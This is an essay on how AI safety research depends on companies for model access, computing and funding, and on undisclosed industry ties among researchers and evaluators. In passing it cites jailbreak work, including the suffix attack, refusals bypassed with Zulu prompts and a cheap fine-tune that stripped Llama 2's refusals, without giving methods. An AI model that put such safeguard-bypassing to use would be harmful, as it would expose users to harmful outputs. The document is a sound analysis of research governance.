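Anyone with a ChatGPT account could check the 2023 suffix attack in minutes. Most safety questions are harder to test. Some require a model's internal parameters and weeks on expensive processors, and some require records that only the company has. A company can therefore make some research easy and other research nearly impossible without commenting on an academic's choice of topic.

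### What each level of access permits

The lowest level of access is the website or app that the public uses. An API lets researchers run automated tests on a larger scale, and companies give some researchers free credits to use it. Some companies also offer fine-tuning, in which they train a model further on examples the customer supplies but don't release its parameters. Researchers can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Only employees and a few invited outsiders work with unreleased models and internal records.

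| Access | What a researcher can study | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public website or app | How the finished product answers, including its memory and filters | Large automated tests; whether the model or a filter caused a refusal |
| API, with or without research credits | Answers to thousands of prompts | Features that exist only in the app; the model's internal activity |
| Fine-tuning through the company | How extra training changes a commercial model's behaviour | What changed inside the model |
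| Open weights | Internal activity; the effects of retraining | Filters around commercial products; how customers use them |
| Internal access | Unreleased models, stages of training, usage records | Anything the company declines to share |

Testers who use a website or an ordinary API have "black-box" access, meaning they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish this from grey-box access, which reveals part of the model's workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access reveals everything and lets the tester retrain the model. The level of access matters in research on dangerous abilities. If a public chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxin, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model is capable of explaining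 it. A tester who can train away the refusals has a much better chance of finding out.

Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders could use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that a malicious tester could get help with a cyberattack from a version that never refuses requests. They think companies could manage these risks with precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators also get little time. Apollo, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. On that deadline, evaluators will probably run tests they already have rather than design new ones.

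Research credits pay for more prompts but don't show the researcher any more of the model, and the company can still end the work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African AI evaluation projects. They treated philanthropic grants as under the researchers' control for the funded period, but credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for models, money or computing were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, since the study counted being able to continue without a provider's approval as part of independence. Still, the description fits a doctoral student who needs another round of credits to finish a thesis.

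### A study of dependence on a chatbot

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether ChatGPT makes some of its users dependent on it. With an ordinary account, the psychologist could pose as a lonely user for a month and record whether the chatbot encourages longer conversations, but this would not measure whether anyone becomes dependent.

An API would allow thousands of such conversations, but they might not resemble real use. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), on health chatbots, points out that the consumer product may use account memory, browsing context and safety layers that an API test would miss. Running thousands of tests through the website instead could trigger bot detection and breach the terms of service.

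With an open-weight model, the psychologist could randomly assign volunteers to one of two versions of a chatbot, one much warmer than the other, and compare how much each group still used it after six weeks. This would be good evidence of cause and effect, but only for an unfamiliar chatbot and for people who had agreed to take part. The experiment could also miss rare cases. If one user in 200 becomes seriously dependent, a study of 200 people has a 37 per cent chance of including no such users.

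OpenAI's usage logs would cover those rare cases and show how each person's use changed over months, including whether it rose after an update altered the chatbot's tone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a system was developed and deployed, which would include these logs. Even full white-box access would not provide this information, because a model's parameters contain no record of who uses it or when.

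The psychologist would also need to survey the users, because the logs can't show whether a heavy user has lost friends or had few to begin with. People also expect their chats to stay private, so OpenAI has a respectable reason to refuse to share the logs as well as a self-interested one.

### Reliance on company models in 2022

Even academics with no industry tie usually depend on companies' models. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) measured this dependence in a random sample of 100 of the 829 papers at EMNLP 2022, a language-processing conference. The researchers recorded which datasets and pre-trained models each paper used and which earlier results it tried to beat. They counted each of these as industry work if at least one of its authors had a company affiliation.

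Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning a model already trained on a large body of data. Among the 50 papers with only academic authors, 43 did. Nearly all of the pre-trained models came from industry. Among the important works from 2022 that the sample cited, most of the models, datasets and best previous results had an industry affiliation, compared with only 13.3 per cent of all papers in the ACL Anthology that year.

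That comparison probably exaggerates the dependence, because researchers cite the most useful models and the highest scores, and the richest laboratories would produce a disproportionate share of both in any expensive field.

In the survey, 11 of the 50 academic papers analysed existing models or methods, compared with 5 of the 44 industry papers. Aitken and colleagues point out that this kind of research needs little computing power. The numbers are small, but academics may have been choosing questions they had enough computing power to study.

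Aitken and colleagues state that their "work is not proof of industry capture". They say that proving capture would require showing that reliance on companies had changed the questions researchers asked or how they discussed their results. They suggest comparing periods or branches of the field that have more industry presence with those that have less.

The survey is out of date because it covers papers written before the release of ChatGPT, when a typical project could download the model it needed. A new count should separate downloaded models from those used through a company's API, because a company can change or withdraw an API model during a project.

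### The computers academics have

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. About 60 per cent were doctoral students. Most respondents could use one to eight graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, for days at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 66 per cent rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines three out of five or lower. The team found respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat channels, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

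A researcher at a workshop reported in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) said that large jobs sat in the queue for shared campus machines and never ran. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources.

These limits affect some safety topics much more than others. Between 70 and 80 per cent of Khandelwal's respondents used their processors for work such as fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones. Such work is enough to study many jailbreak attacks and defences. Only 17 per cent had trained even a small language model from scratch. Students need far more computing power to study how a dangerous tendency develops during training, or whether different training data would prevent it.

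A company fellowship can relieve the shortage. Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing. In 2024 Amazon charged about $650,000 to reserve a machine with eight NVIDIA A100 processors for five years, roughly $1.86 per processor per hour. At that price, $15,000 would run about 11 A100s continuously for a month. A fellow can't sign a five-year contract, though, and rental prices have changed since then. At $3 per processor per hour, the same budget would run about seven A100s.

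Eleven A100s are nearly three times what a typical academic in the survey could use, and a fellow who rents them avoids the campus queue. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. At the 2024 price, a fellow could therefore train four such models a month, but a version with 6.9 billion parameters would take almost two months' budget. The budget is plenty for experiments on small models but far too little to build anything comparable to Claude, so fellows who want to study the strongest models still have to use the ones companies provide.

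### The safe harbour proposal

Academics who can afford to test a commercial model may still break its owner's rules by doing so. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to protect outsiders who test their products in good faith (*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). One of the 23 authors was Yong, the Brown student who had got past GPT-4's refusals with requests in Zulu.

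OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and other companies prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests in their terms of service. They wrote these terms to deter criminals, but the wording also covered a professor checking whether a filter worked. A company could close the professor's account without explanation or appeal, and could also sue. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The group withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how serious the cases were. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator could reproduce existing work.

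Longpre and colleagues argue that the rules also affected which problems researchers studied, giving them a reason to choose milder ones, such as harmless text prompts, over offensive images or attacks on models that can use other software. Many researchers waited to see what others got away with and then copied it. Most testing concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, which people could attack on their own computers, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

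The evidence for this comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone whom the rules had put off safety research altogether, so the true effect could be larger than they describe. But academics still wrote many papers about jailbreaks despite the ban on them.

Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's researcher programmes, while people without connections might never hear back. If that is right, a former intern has an advantage in getting access over an equally good student who has never worked at a company.

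The proposal asked companies for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities, or a public body such as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), could decide which researchers to trust, so that companies wouldn't be the sole judges of good faith.

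Longpre and colleagues would require anyone claiming protection to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, which is their answer to the concern that criminals would pose as researchers. This works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking for bomb instructions has to decide at once whether to cut them off. To protect researchers' accounts, the company would need a list of approved researchers or a quick appeals process.

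After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though what this covered remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. But the Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2024 that few of the companies that had promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to report flaws had done so.

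By 2026 the safe harbour proposal had made some progress, though little of it in practice. In January HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who find software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety as well as security. In the same month *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) was still recommending legal and technical safe harbours, and noted that developers could offer similar protections by contract without waiting for legislation. In June *Testing the Black Box* found that researchers still had no reliable way to get permission for large tests of consumer chatbots.

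Companies have offered selected evaluators much deeper access than a safe harbour would provide. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges and see models before release. However, the companies control the terms, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly strict terms could prevent evaluators from following up unexpected findings. A safe harbour would protect any academic who kept to the rules, including those the company would not have invited.

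### Computing and money from other sources

Open-weight models give academics the most freedom because academics can run them on their own machines, without an account that a company could suspend. Academics still depend on a company's decision to release the model, and the licence can impose conditions. Llama 2's licence, for example, ends if a user brings an intellectual property claim over the model's output.

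The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit with an author on the suffix attack paper, gives safety researchers free access to computing power. *Compute Cluster* describes 256 A100 GPUs, but CAIS's documentation now lists 80, running on Oracle cloud servers. At the 2024 price, renting 80 A100s costs about as much as the computing budgets of seven Anthropic fellows, and Anthropic has funded more than 200 fellows. CAIS has limited new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. By mid-2025, Schmidt Sciences had awarded more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects.

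Public computing schemes can be larger. Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that Swiss universities would soon share 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 processors, the generation after the A100. The American national scheme, NAIRR, also gives researchers access to computing, but AI developers contribute some of its credits.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers money as well as computing power through the Alignment Project. AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million and backers that included Anthropic. Amazon also promised up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. The full company share must be higher, but the announcements don't include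 figures for Anthropic or Microsoft.

The UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the selection and only funds additional projects that experts have already vetted. This is plausible for the first round, because AISI already had a large pool of reviewed proposals when OpenAI announced its grant. In later rounds, AISI might want to keep its donors happy, though there is no sign that this has affected its choices.

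Companies have other connections to the fund. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who need ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The fund's advisers include a Google DeepMind researcher and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-wrote the suffix attack paper. Kolter also has a grant from Schmidt Sciences, which describes him as an OpenAI board member. Academics who turn down all company grants could therefore still find people from AI companies advising the alternatives.

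### Whether this funding leads to different questions

The Alignment Project appears to fund different work than the company fellowships do. Its grants cover subjects such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control advanced AI. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Both projects are closer to long-run alignment work and are unlikely to improve a company's jailbreak filters soon.

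AISI and OpenAI both wanted this kind of research. OpenAI says companies are well placed to do work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power, while outsiders can explore theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. If academics accepted this division of labour, industry money would draw them away from work on product defences, and fewer outsiders would test the products.

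The fund doesn't fill the gap in research on deployment harms. AISI asks for ways to stop misaligned AI systems from endangering collective security, so a study of ordinary users' dependence on ChatGPT would probably not qualify. Anthropic's best-known fellowship projects leave out much the same topic. Commercial interest may be part of the reason at Anthropic, but AISI is a government body and doesn't sell a chatbot, so a focus on catastrophic risk could produce the same gap without a commercial motive.

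Some research on the CAIS cluster looks like the work that companies support. It includes the suffix attack and a project that reduced Llama 2's refusals of harmful requests to below 1 per cent for a few hundred dollars. The cluster's list of supported papers also includes work by Wagner, Sitawarin and Chen, the Berkeley researchers who later worked with or joined companies. But the list also has tests of whether models lie or seek power, and a broad assessment of GPT models that covered stereotypes and privacy.

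These comparisons can't show what the same people would have studied with different funding. AISI could help answer that because it has detailed proposals from 41 shortlisted teams that it didn't fund. If some of them later took company money, researchers could compare their later work with those proposals. A second round would supply more cases, but its timing is uncertain. In February the government said the round would open that summer, while UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

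## How many papers have industry ties, and how many say so

Several teams have estimated the share of AI papers with industry ties, with results ranging from about 2 per cent to nearly half. Much of the variation comes from differences in what each team counted as a tie. None of the estimates covers safety research on its own.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, searched language research for authors with company affiliations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* used acknowledgements to find papers that companies helped fund. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted AI preprints by where their authors worked. The preprints came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review.

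| Study | Papers | What counts as a tie | Share of papers with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 in language research, 2000–2024 | At least one author lists a company | 27.65 per cent overall; more than a third in 2024 |
| *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* | 49,811 at ten AI conferences, 1998–2022 | The acknowledgements name a company as a funder | Under 2 per cent in 2015; 11 per cent in 2020; 9 per cent in 2022 |
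| Maganur and Kejriwal | About 127,000 AI preprints, 2021–2025 | At least one author works for a company | About 36 per cent in both 2021 and 2025 |

### Company authors

Bosten and Kleinberg's software labelled an affiliation as industry if it contained a brand name or a corporate abbreviation such as "Ltd" or "GmbH". The share of papers with a company author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36 per cent in 2022. Over the whole period, the share was 18 per cent at workshops and 35 per cent at EMNLP. Just 2.68 per cent of all papers had only industry authors, so about nine in ten papers with a company author also listed a university or another non-commercial institution.

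Bosten and Kleinberg say that every paper with a company author has a conflict of interest. They mean that the author has an interest that could have made their judgement less reliable, not that it did.

The measured share of papers with industry ties depends heavily on which companies are counted. Abdalla and colleagues found a company author on only 14 per cent of language papers from 2022, but they searched for just the 100 largest listed technology firms. The share also varies by subject. According to *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021), companies and universities jointly wrote nearly half of the papers at the top five computer vision conferences in 2019.

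### Company money

The funding figures are lower partly because a company can produce papers without awarding a grant. A paper written only by Google staff may have no outside funder to acknowledge, so a search of acknowledgements would probably count it as unfunded. Between 2018 and 2022, 51 per cent of the conference papers acknowledged public or non-profit money, 10 per cent acknowledged company money and 39 per cent named no funder.

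Authors sometimes forget to list a grant, and may not think of free computing time or access to a model as funding, so the true company share is probably higher. NeurIPS is missing from the ten conferences because the researchers couldn't find it in their version of the publication database Scopus. The abstract of *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* gives the period as 1998 to 2022, but a table in the paper describes the same 49,811 papers as five years' work, so it is unclear how many papers the earlier percentages are based on.

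The fall from 11 to 9 per cent after 2020 may have come from firms cutting costs, or publishing important work as technical reports on their own websites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, rather than from a loss of interest in research.

### Preprints since 2021

The number of AI preprints with a company author rose from about 4,500 in 2021 to 16,300 in 2025, but purely academic preprints grew almost as fast. Adding up Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted totals gives a company share of 36 per cent in both years, with a dip to 32 per cent in 2023.

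These figures are quite rough. Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to classify affiliations, and it classified 93 of 100 test papers correctly. It had too little information to classify 37 per cent of the 2025 preprints. The researchers checked 50 of the unclassified papers from each year by hand and assumed that the rest were similar. With a sample this small, chance alone could move the 2025 share by about 5 percentage points in either direction.

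They also asked whether academics and company researchers write together as often as they would if teams formed at random. If a is the fraction of authors who work at universities and c is the fraction who work at companies, the probability that a random team of k people includes both is:

P = 1 − aᵏ − cᵏ

If a quarter of authors worked at companies and teams formed at random, for example, about 76 per cent of five-person teams would be mixed. The real share was usually between 15 and 25 per cent. Maganur and Kejriwal divided the real share by the expected one and got 0.23 to 0.37 in most months, or 0.33 to 0.47 after adjusting for the unclassified papers.

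They interpret this as a deepening divide between universities and companies. But people mostly write with their own colleagues and students, so any two groups of universities would probably also score well below 1. The score also stayed fairly stable over the five years, which doesn't fit well with a deepening divide.

### What an affiliation leaves out

An author can be tied to a company through an affiliation, a grant or a past job. Counting affiliations misses former interns who list only their university. Searching acknowledgements misses them too, unless the company helped fund the paper. An adviser with a Google grant for another project might see no reason to mention it.

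Counts can also exaggerate industry's role, because a paper with one company author out of twenty counts the same as one that a company team wrote almost alone.

Counts also don't show whose ideas other researchers take up. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, tried to measure this by following phrases through citations, using the abstracts of about 166,000 AI papers and data ending in 2020. For each phrase, they found the papers that cited an earlier paper containing it and counted how many repeated it. They did this separately for phrases in papers by academics, by 17 large technology firms, and by the two together.

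About 54 per cent of joint papers had no citations from other papers in the sample, compared with 61 per cent of papers by the large firms alone and 65 per cent of academic papers. Among papers with at least one citation, though, joint papers and company papers were cited about equally often, and both were cited more often than academic papers.

Phrases from academic papers and from the large firms' papers spread about equally well on average. But when the same phrase appeared in both, researchers were more likely to repeat it after citing the firms' version. Giziński and colleagues conclude that the claim that large companies dominate AI research is too simple. They also conclude that dividing papers into academic and corporate hides those that academics and companies wrote together.

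They make a good case for treating joint papers separately, but their evidence against company dominance is weaker. Their method measures who spreads a phrase, not who thought of it, and their list of fast-spreading phrases includes words like "paper" and "results". Almost 98 per cent of the papers they studied were purely academic, and medical terms made up the largest group of fast-spreading phrases, so the sample may not resemble the work published at the conferences safety researchers use. The sample also ends two years before ChatGPT was released.

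### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Nobody seems to have searched systematically for undisclosed industry ties in language model safety research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) did so for social media research in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, which covers 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched a publication database and company announcements of grants and fellowships for each author's links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted jobs, funding and joint papers with company staff as links, and checked every job and grant by hand. They included a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

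Eight per cent of the papers had a company employee as an author, and another 12 per cent mentioned a tie somewhere, such as in the funding statement. Ties were visible in 20 per cent of the papers, but the team found them for 49 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie. Disclosure had not clearly improved over time.

Some of these ties are weak. Joint papers were the most common kind, and the definition appears to include joint papers on unrelated subjects. An author who wrote with a Microsoft researcher three years earlier might not think of this as a competing interest. But the team missed many stronger ties. When they compared public records with journal editors' CVs, the records contained only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

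Only 21 per cent of authors had an industry tie, and support was concentrated among a few of them. The top tenth of authors had 79 per cent of all company-years, where a company-year is one year of funding from or collaboration with one company. One person had 33 company-years. Almost all authors with six or more papers in these journals had a tie.

Researchers with ties also help decide what gets published. Of the 80 academics who edited papers in the sample, 34 per cent had a tie. The editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed the editor's tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of all the papers had a tied author, editor or reviewer. This estimate is less certain than the others because it relies partly on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named and may not be typical.

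To see whether researchers with industry ties chose different topics, the team grouped papers that cited similar sources. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were unusually common in research on how misinformation spreads, which often tests why people share false headlines. They were rare in research on platform dynamics, the area most likely to reveal harm from the product's design.

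Misinformation papers received half as many citations each as papers on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar citation totals. If company money paid for some of the extra papers, it may have raised the topic's profile just by increasing the number of papers.

This pattern would suit companies that would rather blame users than their products. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether industry ties changed what researchers studied or whether companies supported people who already studied users.

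In safety research, the equivalent pattern would be many industry ties among people who develop jailbreak defences and few among people who study dependence on chatbots. A team checking for this could start with published CVs and fellowship announcements. It would also need the names of former interns and of researchers who received free credits, which companies rarely publish.

### What authors have to disclose

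The main language conferences have had looser rules than these journals. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in February 2025, the code of ethics of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the conferences, did not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement. Many academic journals would have required the same researchers to declare their ties. ACL may have changed its rules since.

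Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that authors tick a box or write a short statement when they submit a paper, saying whether they have a conflict of interest and what kind. This would be easy and would help readers. It probably wouldn't be enough, because the social media papers appeared in journals that already had disclosure policies, yet fewer than half of those with industry ties disclosed them. Separate questions about jobs, internships, grants and free computing over the past few years would be harder to misunderstand than a general question about competing interests.

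Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a good example of fuller disclosure in their own paper. They list conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for, a paid talk at Amazon, Microsoft's support for a research centre, and a 2018 Meta grant that one of them worked on without receiving any of the money. They would also like independent researchers to state which ties they don't have, instead of only declaring no competing interests.

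### Whether AI evaluators are independent

A similar dispute concerns the organisations that test companies' models from outside. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such organisations. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, and many university professors signed it. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that a company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings.

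Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the social media study, thinks that evaluators can be entangled with the industry even if they meet these conditions. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how money and staff move among AI companies, charities and the forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and people move between all three kinds of organization. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell. The argument is more about whether the public has good reason to trust the evaluators, and these ties don't show that any evaluation was biased.

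The evaluators do have policies on conflicts of interest. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents and belongs to the forum, has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a lot of free model access from the companies, which is an industry tie just as an academic's research credits are. In its policy, METR also asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict. The conflict matters if a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman quotes this test and doubts that the evaluators' funding would pass it. METR's public summary of its funding rules lists no limit on donations from people who invest in AI companies.

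After the first article, people involved in the forum referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages that the forum had published in December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has serious gaps. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they left recently, consulted for the company or are discussing a job there. *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about the previous 48 months.

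Bak-Coleman gives several examples. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, while the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. METR seems to have disclosed the job talks anyway, since Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of its report. Another METR employee contributed to a report evaluating OpenAI soon after leaving the company. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI.

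Ties to a competitor can also create a conflict. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the four credible but says the arrangement falls short of OpenAI's promise of employee-level access. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not by itself bar Goodfire from the assessment. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

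Stricter rules, such as a long ban on former employees, could leave evaluators with less expertise, because few people outside the companies know how frontier models work. Requiring evaluators to disclose recent jobs and current job talks would have a much smaller downside. Evaluators may also soften their findings because they want a company to invite them back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this. In its letter, the forum does ask for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

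## Who writes safety papers with whom

Counts of company authors don't show which people connect companies and universities. A co-authorship network can help, because it is a map that links any two people who have written a paper together. Anna Thieser and Jack LaViolette, doctoral students in social science at Columbia University, built one for AI safety and described it on the forum LessWrong in *What holds AI safety together?*

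The co-authorship network covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The researchers started with landmark papers and found others through social media, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar. They also checked the selection against four expert reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a safety textbook. They wanted papers that people in the field consider canonical, so the network may not resemble safety research as a whole.

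### How to read the network

A link usually means that two people know each other, but on very large projects some co-authors may never have met, as the physicist Newman pointed out in *Who is the best connected scientist?* Thieser and LaViolette therefore made links weaker on papers with more authors. If a paper has n authors, the link between any two of them has a weight of:

1 / √(n − 1)

This gives each link a weight of 0.5 on a paper with five authors and 0.25 on one with seventeen. Thieser and LaViolette call this Newman's weighting, but according to *Scientific success from the perspective of the strength of weak ties* (2021), Newman's formula divides by n − 1 without taking the square root. Taking the square root favours large teams. An author's sixteen links on the seventeen-person paper add up to 4, while an author's four links on the five-person paper add up to 2. With Newman's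 formula, both totals would be 1.

Thieser and LaViolette also drew a network of institutions. If a paper has a authors from one institution and b from another, it adds a link between the two with a weight of:

ln(1 + ab)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Five authors from each institution give a weight of about 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give about 2.3. The formula is meant to give more weight to collaborations with several people on both sides, but a very large team on one side can also produce a high weight. The many-shot jailbreaking paper, with 30 Anthropic authors and one from Stanford, would get a weight of 3.4, slightly more than a paper with five authors from each side.

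Betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. Suppose Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, but Ana and Carla have never written together. The shortest route between Ana and Carla goes through Ben, so this pair adds 1 to Ben's score. If Dev has also written with both women, there are two equally short routes, and the pair adds a half to Ben's score. Ben's betweenness is the total over all such pairs.

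*Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (2022) uses the term "gatekeepers" for researchers with high betweenness, because they can connect groups that would otherwise be separate. They don't have to publish much. *Preliminary Results of a Scientometric Analysis of the German Information Retrieval Community* (2023) describes one researcher as well connected based on three papers.

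Assortativity measures whether links tend to join things of the same type, such as two universities. If S is the share of links that join the same type and R is the share expected by chance, then:

Assortativity = (S − R) / (1 − R)

A score of 0 means links form at random, and 1 means they never connect different types. In *Mixing patterns in networks*, Newman calculated a score of 0.586 for American college football, in which teams mostly play others in their own regional conference.

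### Companies publish most, but universities are more central

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published more of the 200 papers than any other institutions, but elite universities were the most central on a measure that scores institutions higher when their partners also score highly. Thieser and LaViolette conclude that the companies are comparatively insular. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) also found little co-authorship between the companies and universities they studied.

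*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, says that companies and nonprofits do a growing share of safety work. The universities can still hold a central position because centrality depends on partners as well as output. A company can publish dozens of papers by its own staff and still have fewer outside links than a university whose professors each work with different partners.

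The assortativity of the institutional network was only 0.087. If chance alone would put 40 per cent of links between institutions of the same type, this score would mean that about 45 per cent were. The calculation leaves out the most insular work, so companies and universities may mix less freely than the low score suggests. A paper written entirely by Anthropic staff, for example, adds no link between institutions, so it can't raise the score. Large AI companies are also few and compete with each other, so most of their outside partners are likely to be universities or nonprofits. Maganur and Kejriwal included papers written within a single organisation and found far fewer mixed teams than chance would produce.

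More than 95 per cent of the authors belong to one connected group. The papers have at least nine authors on average, and one shared author is enough to join two teams, so such a large group is not very surprising. In the late 1990s, Newman found that about 93 per cent of biomedical researchers were connected in the same way.

### The people in between

Authors with more than one affiliation across the 200 papers make up under 10 per cent of all authors, but over 60 per cent of the top quarter for betweenness. These figures can't both be right if the top quarter is drawn from all 1,815 authors, because 60 per cent of that quarter would be about 272 people, and at most 181 have several affiliations. Thieser and LaViolette probably took the top quarter from a smaller group, such as authors with a betweenness above zero.

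Many authors must score zero, because someone with only one paper in the corpus can't be on the shortest route between two co-authors, who are already linked directly by that paper. This makes the main finding less surprising. People whose affiliation changes from one paper to the next must have at least two papers, so they can score high. It would be fairer to compare them with authors who published the same number of papers but stayed at one institution. Those who moved might still score higher, since a new job brings new colleagues.

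Most authors with several affiliations had moved in mid-career, rather than publishing at a university as students and then going into industry or a nonprofit. This is only weak evidence that internships do little to connect universities with companies and nonprofits, because the network is poorly suited to detecting interns. A student who spends a summer at a company and writes one well-known paper there has one paper in the corpus and a betweenness of zero.

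The result suggests that the people who connect companies and universities often already had established research interests. They may be harder to steer than students, but they may also have more say over what their new colleagues and former students work on. A professor who moves to a company could bring academic questions into it or start suggesting the company's questions to former colleagues, and the network would look the same in both cases.

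Thieser and LaViolette describe AI safety as a "trading zone" in which institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy "without encroaching on each other's autonomy". They developed the idea with Gil Eyal, a Columbia sociologist. In a March 2025 talk, Eyal and Thieser used 168 job adverts to argue that employers want people who combine academic rigour with industry innovation (announced in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series*, 2025). *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper from August 2026, also emphasises researchers with backgrounds in both academia and industry.

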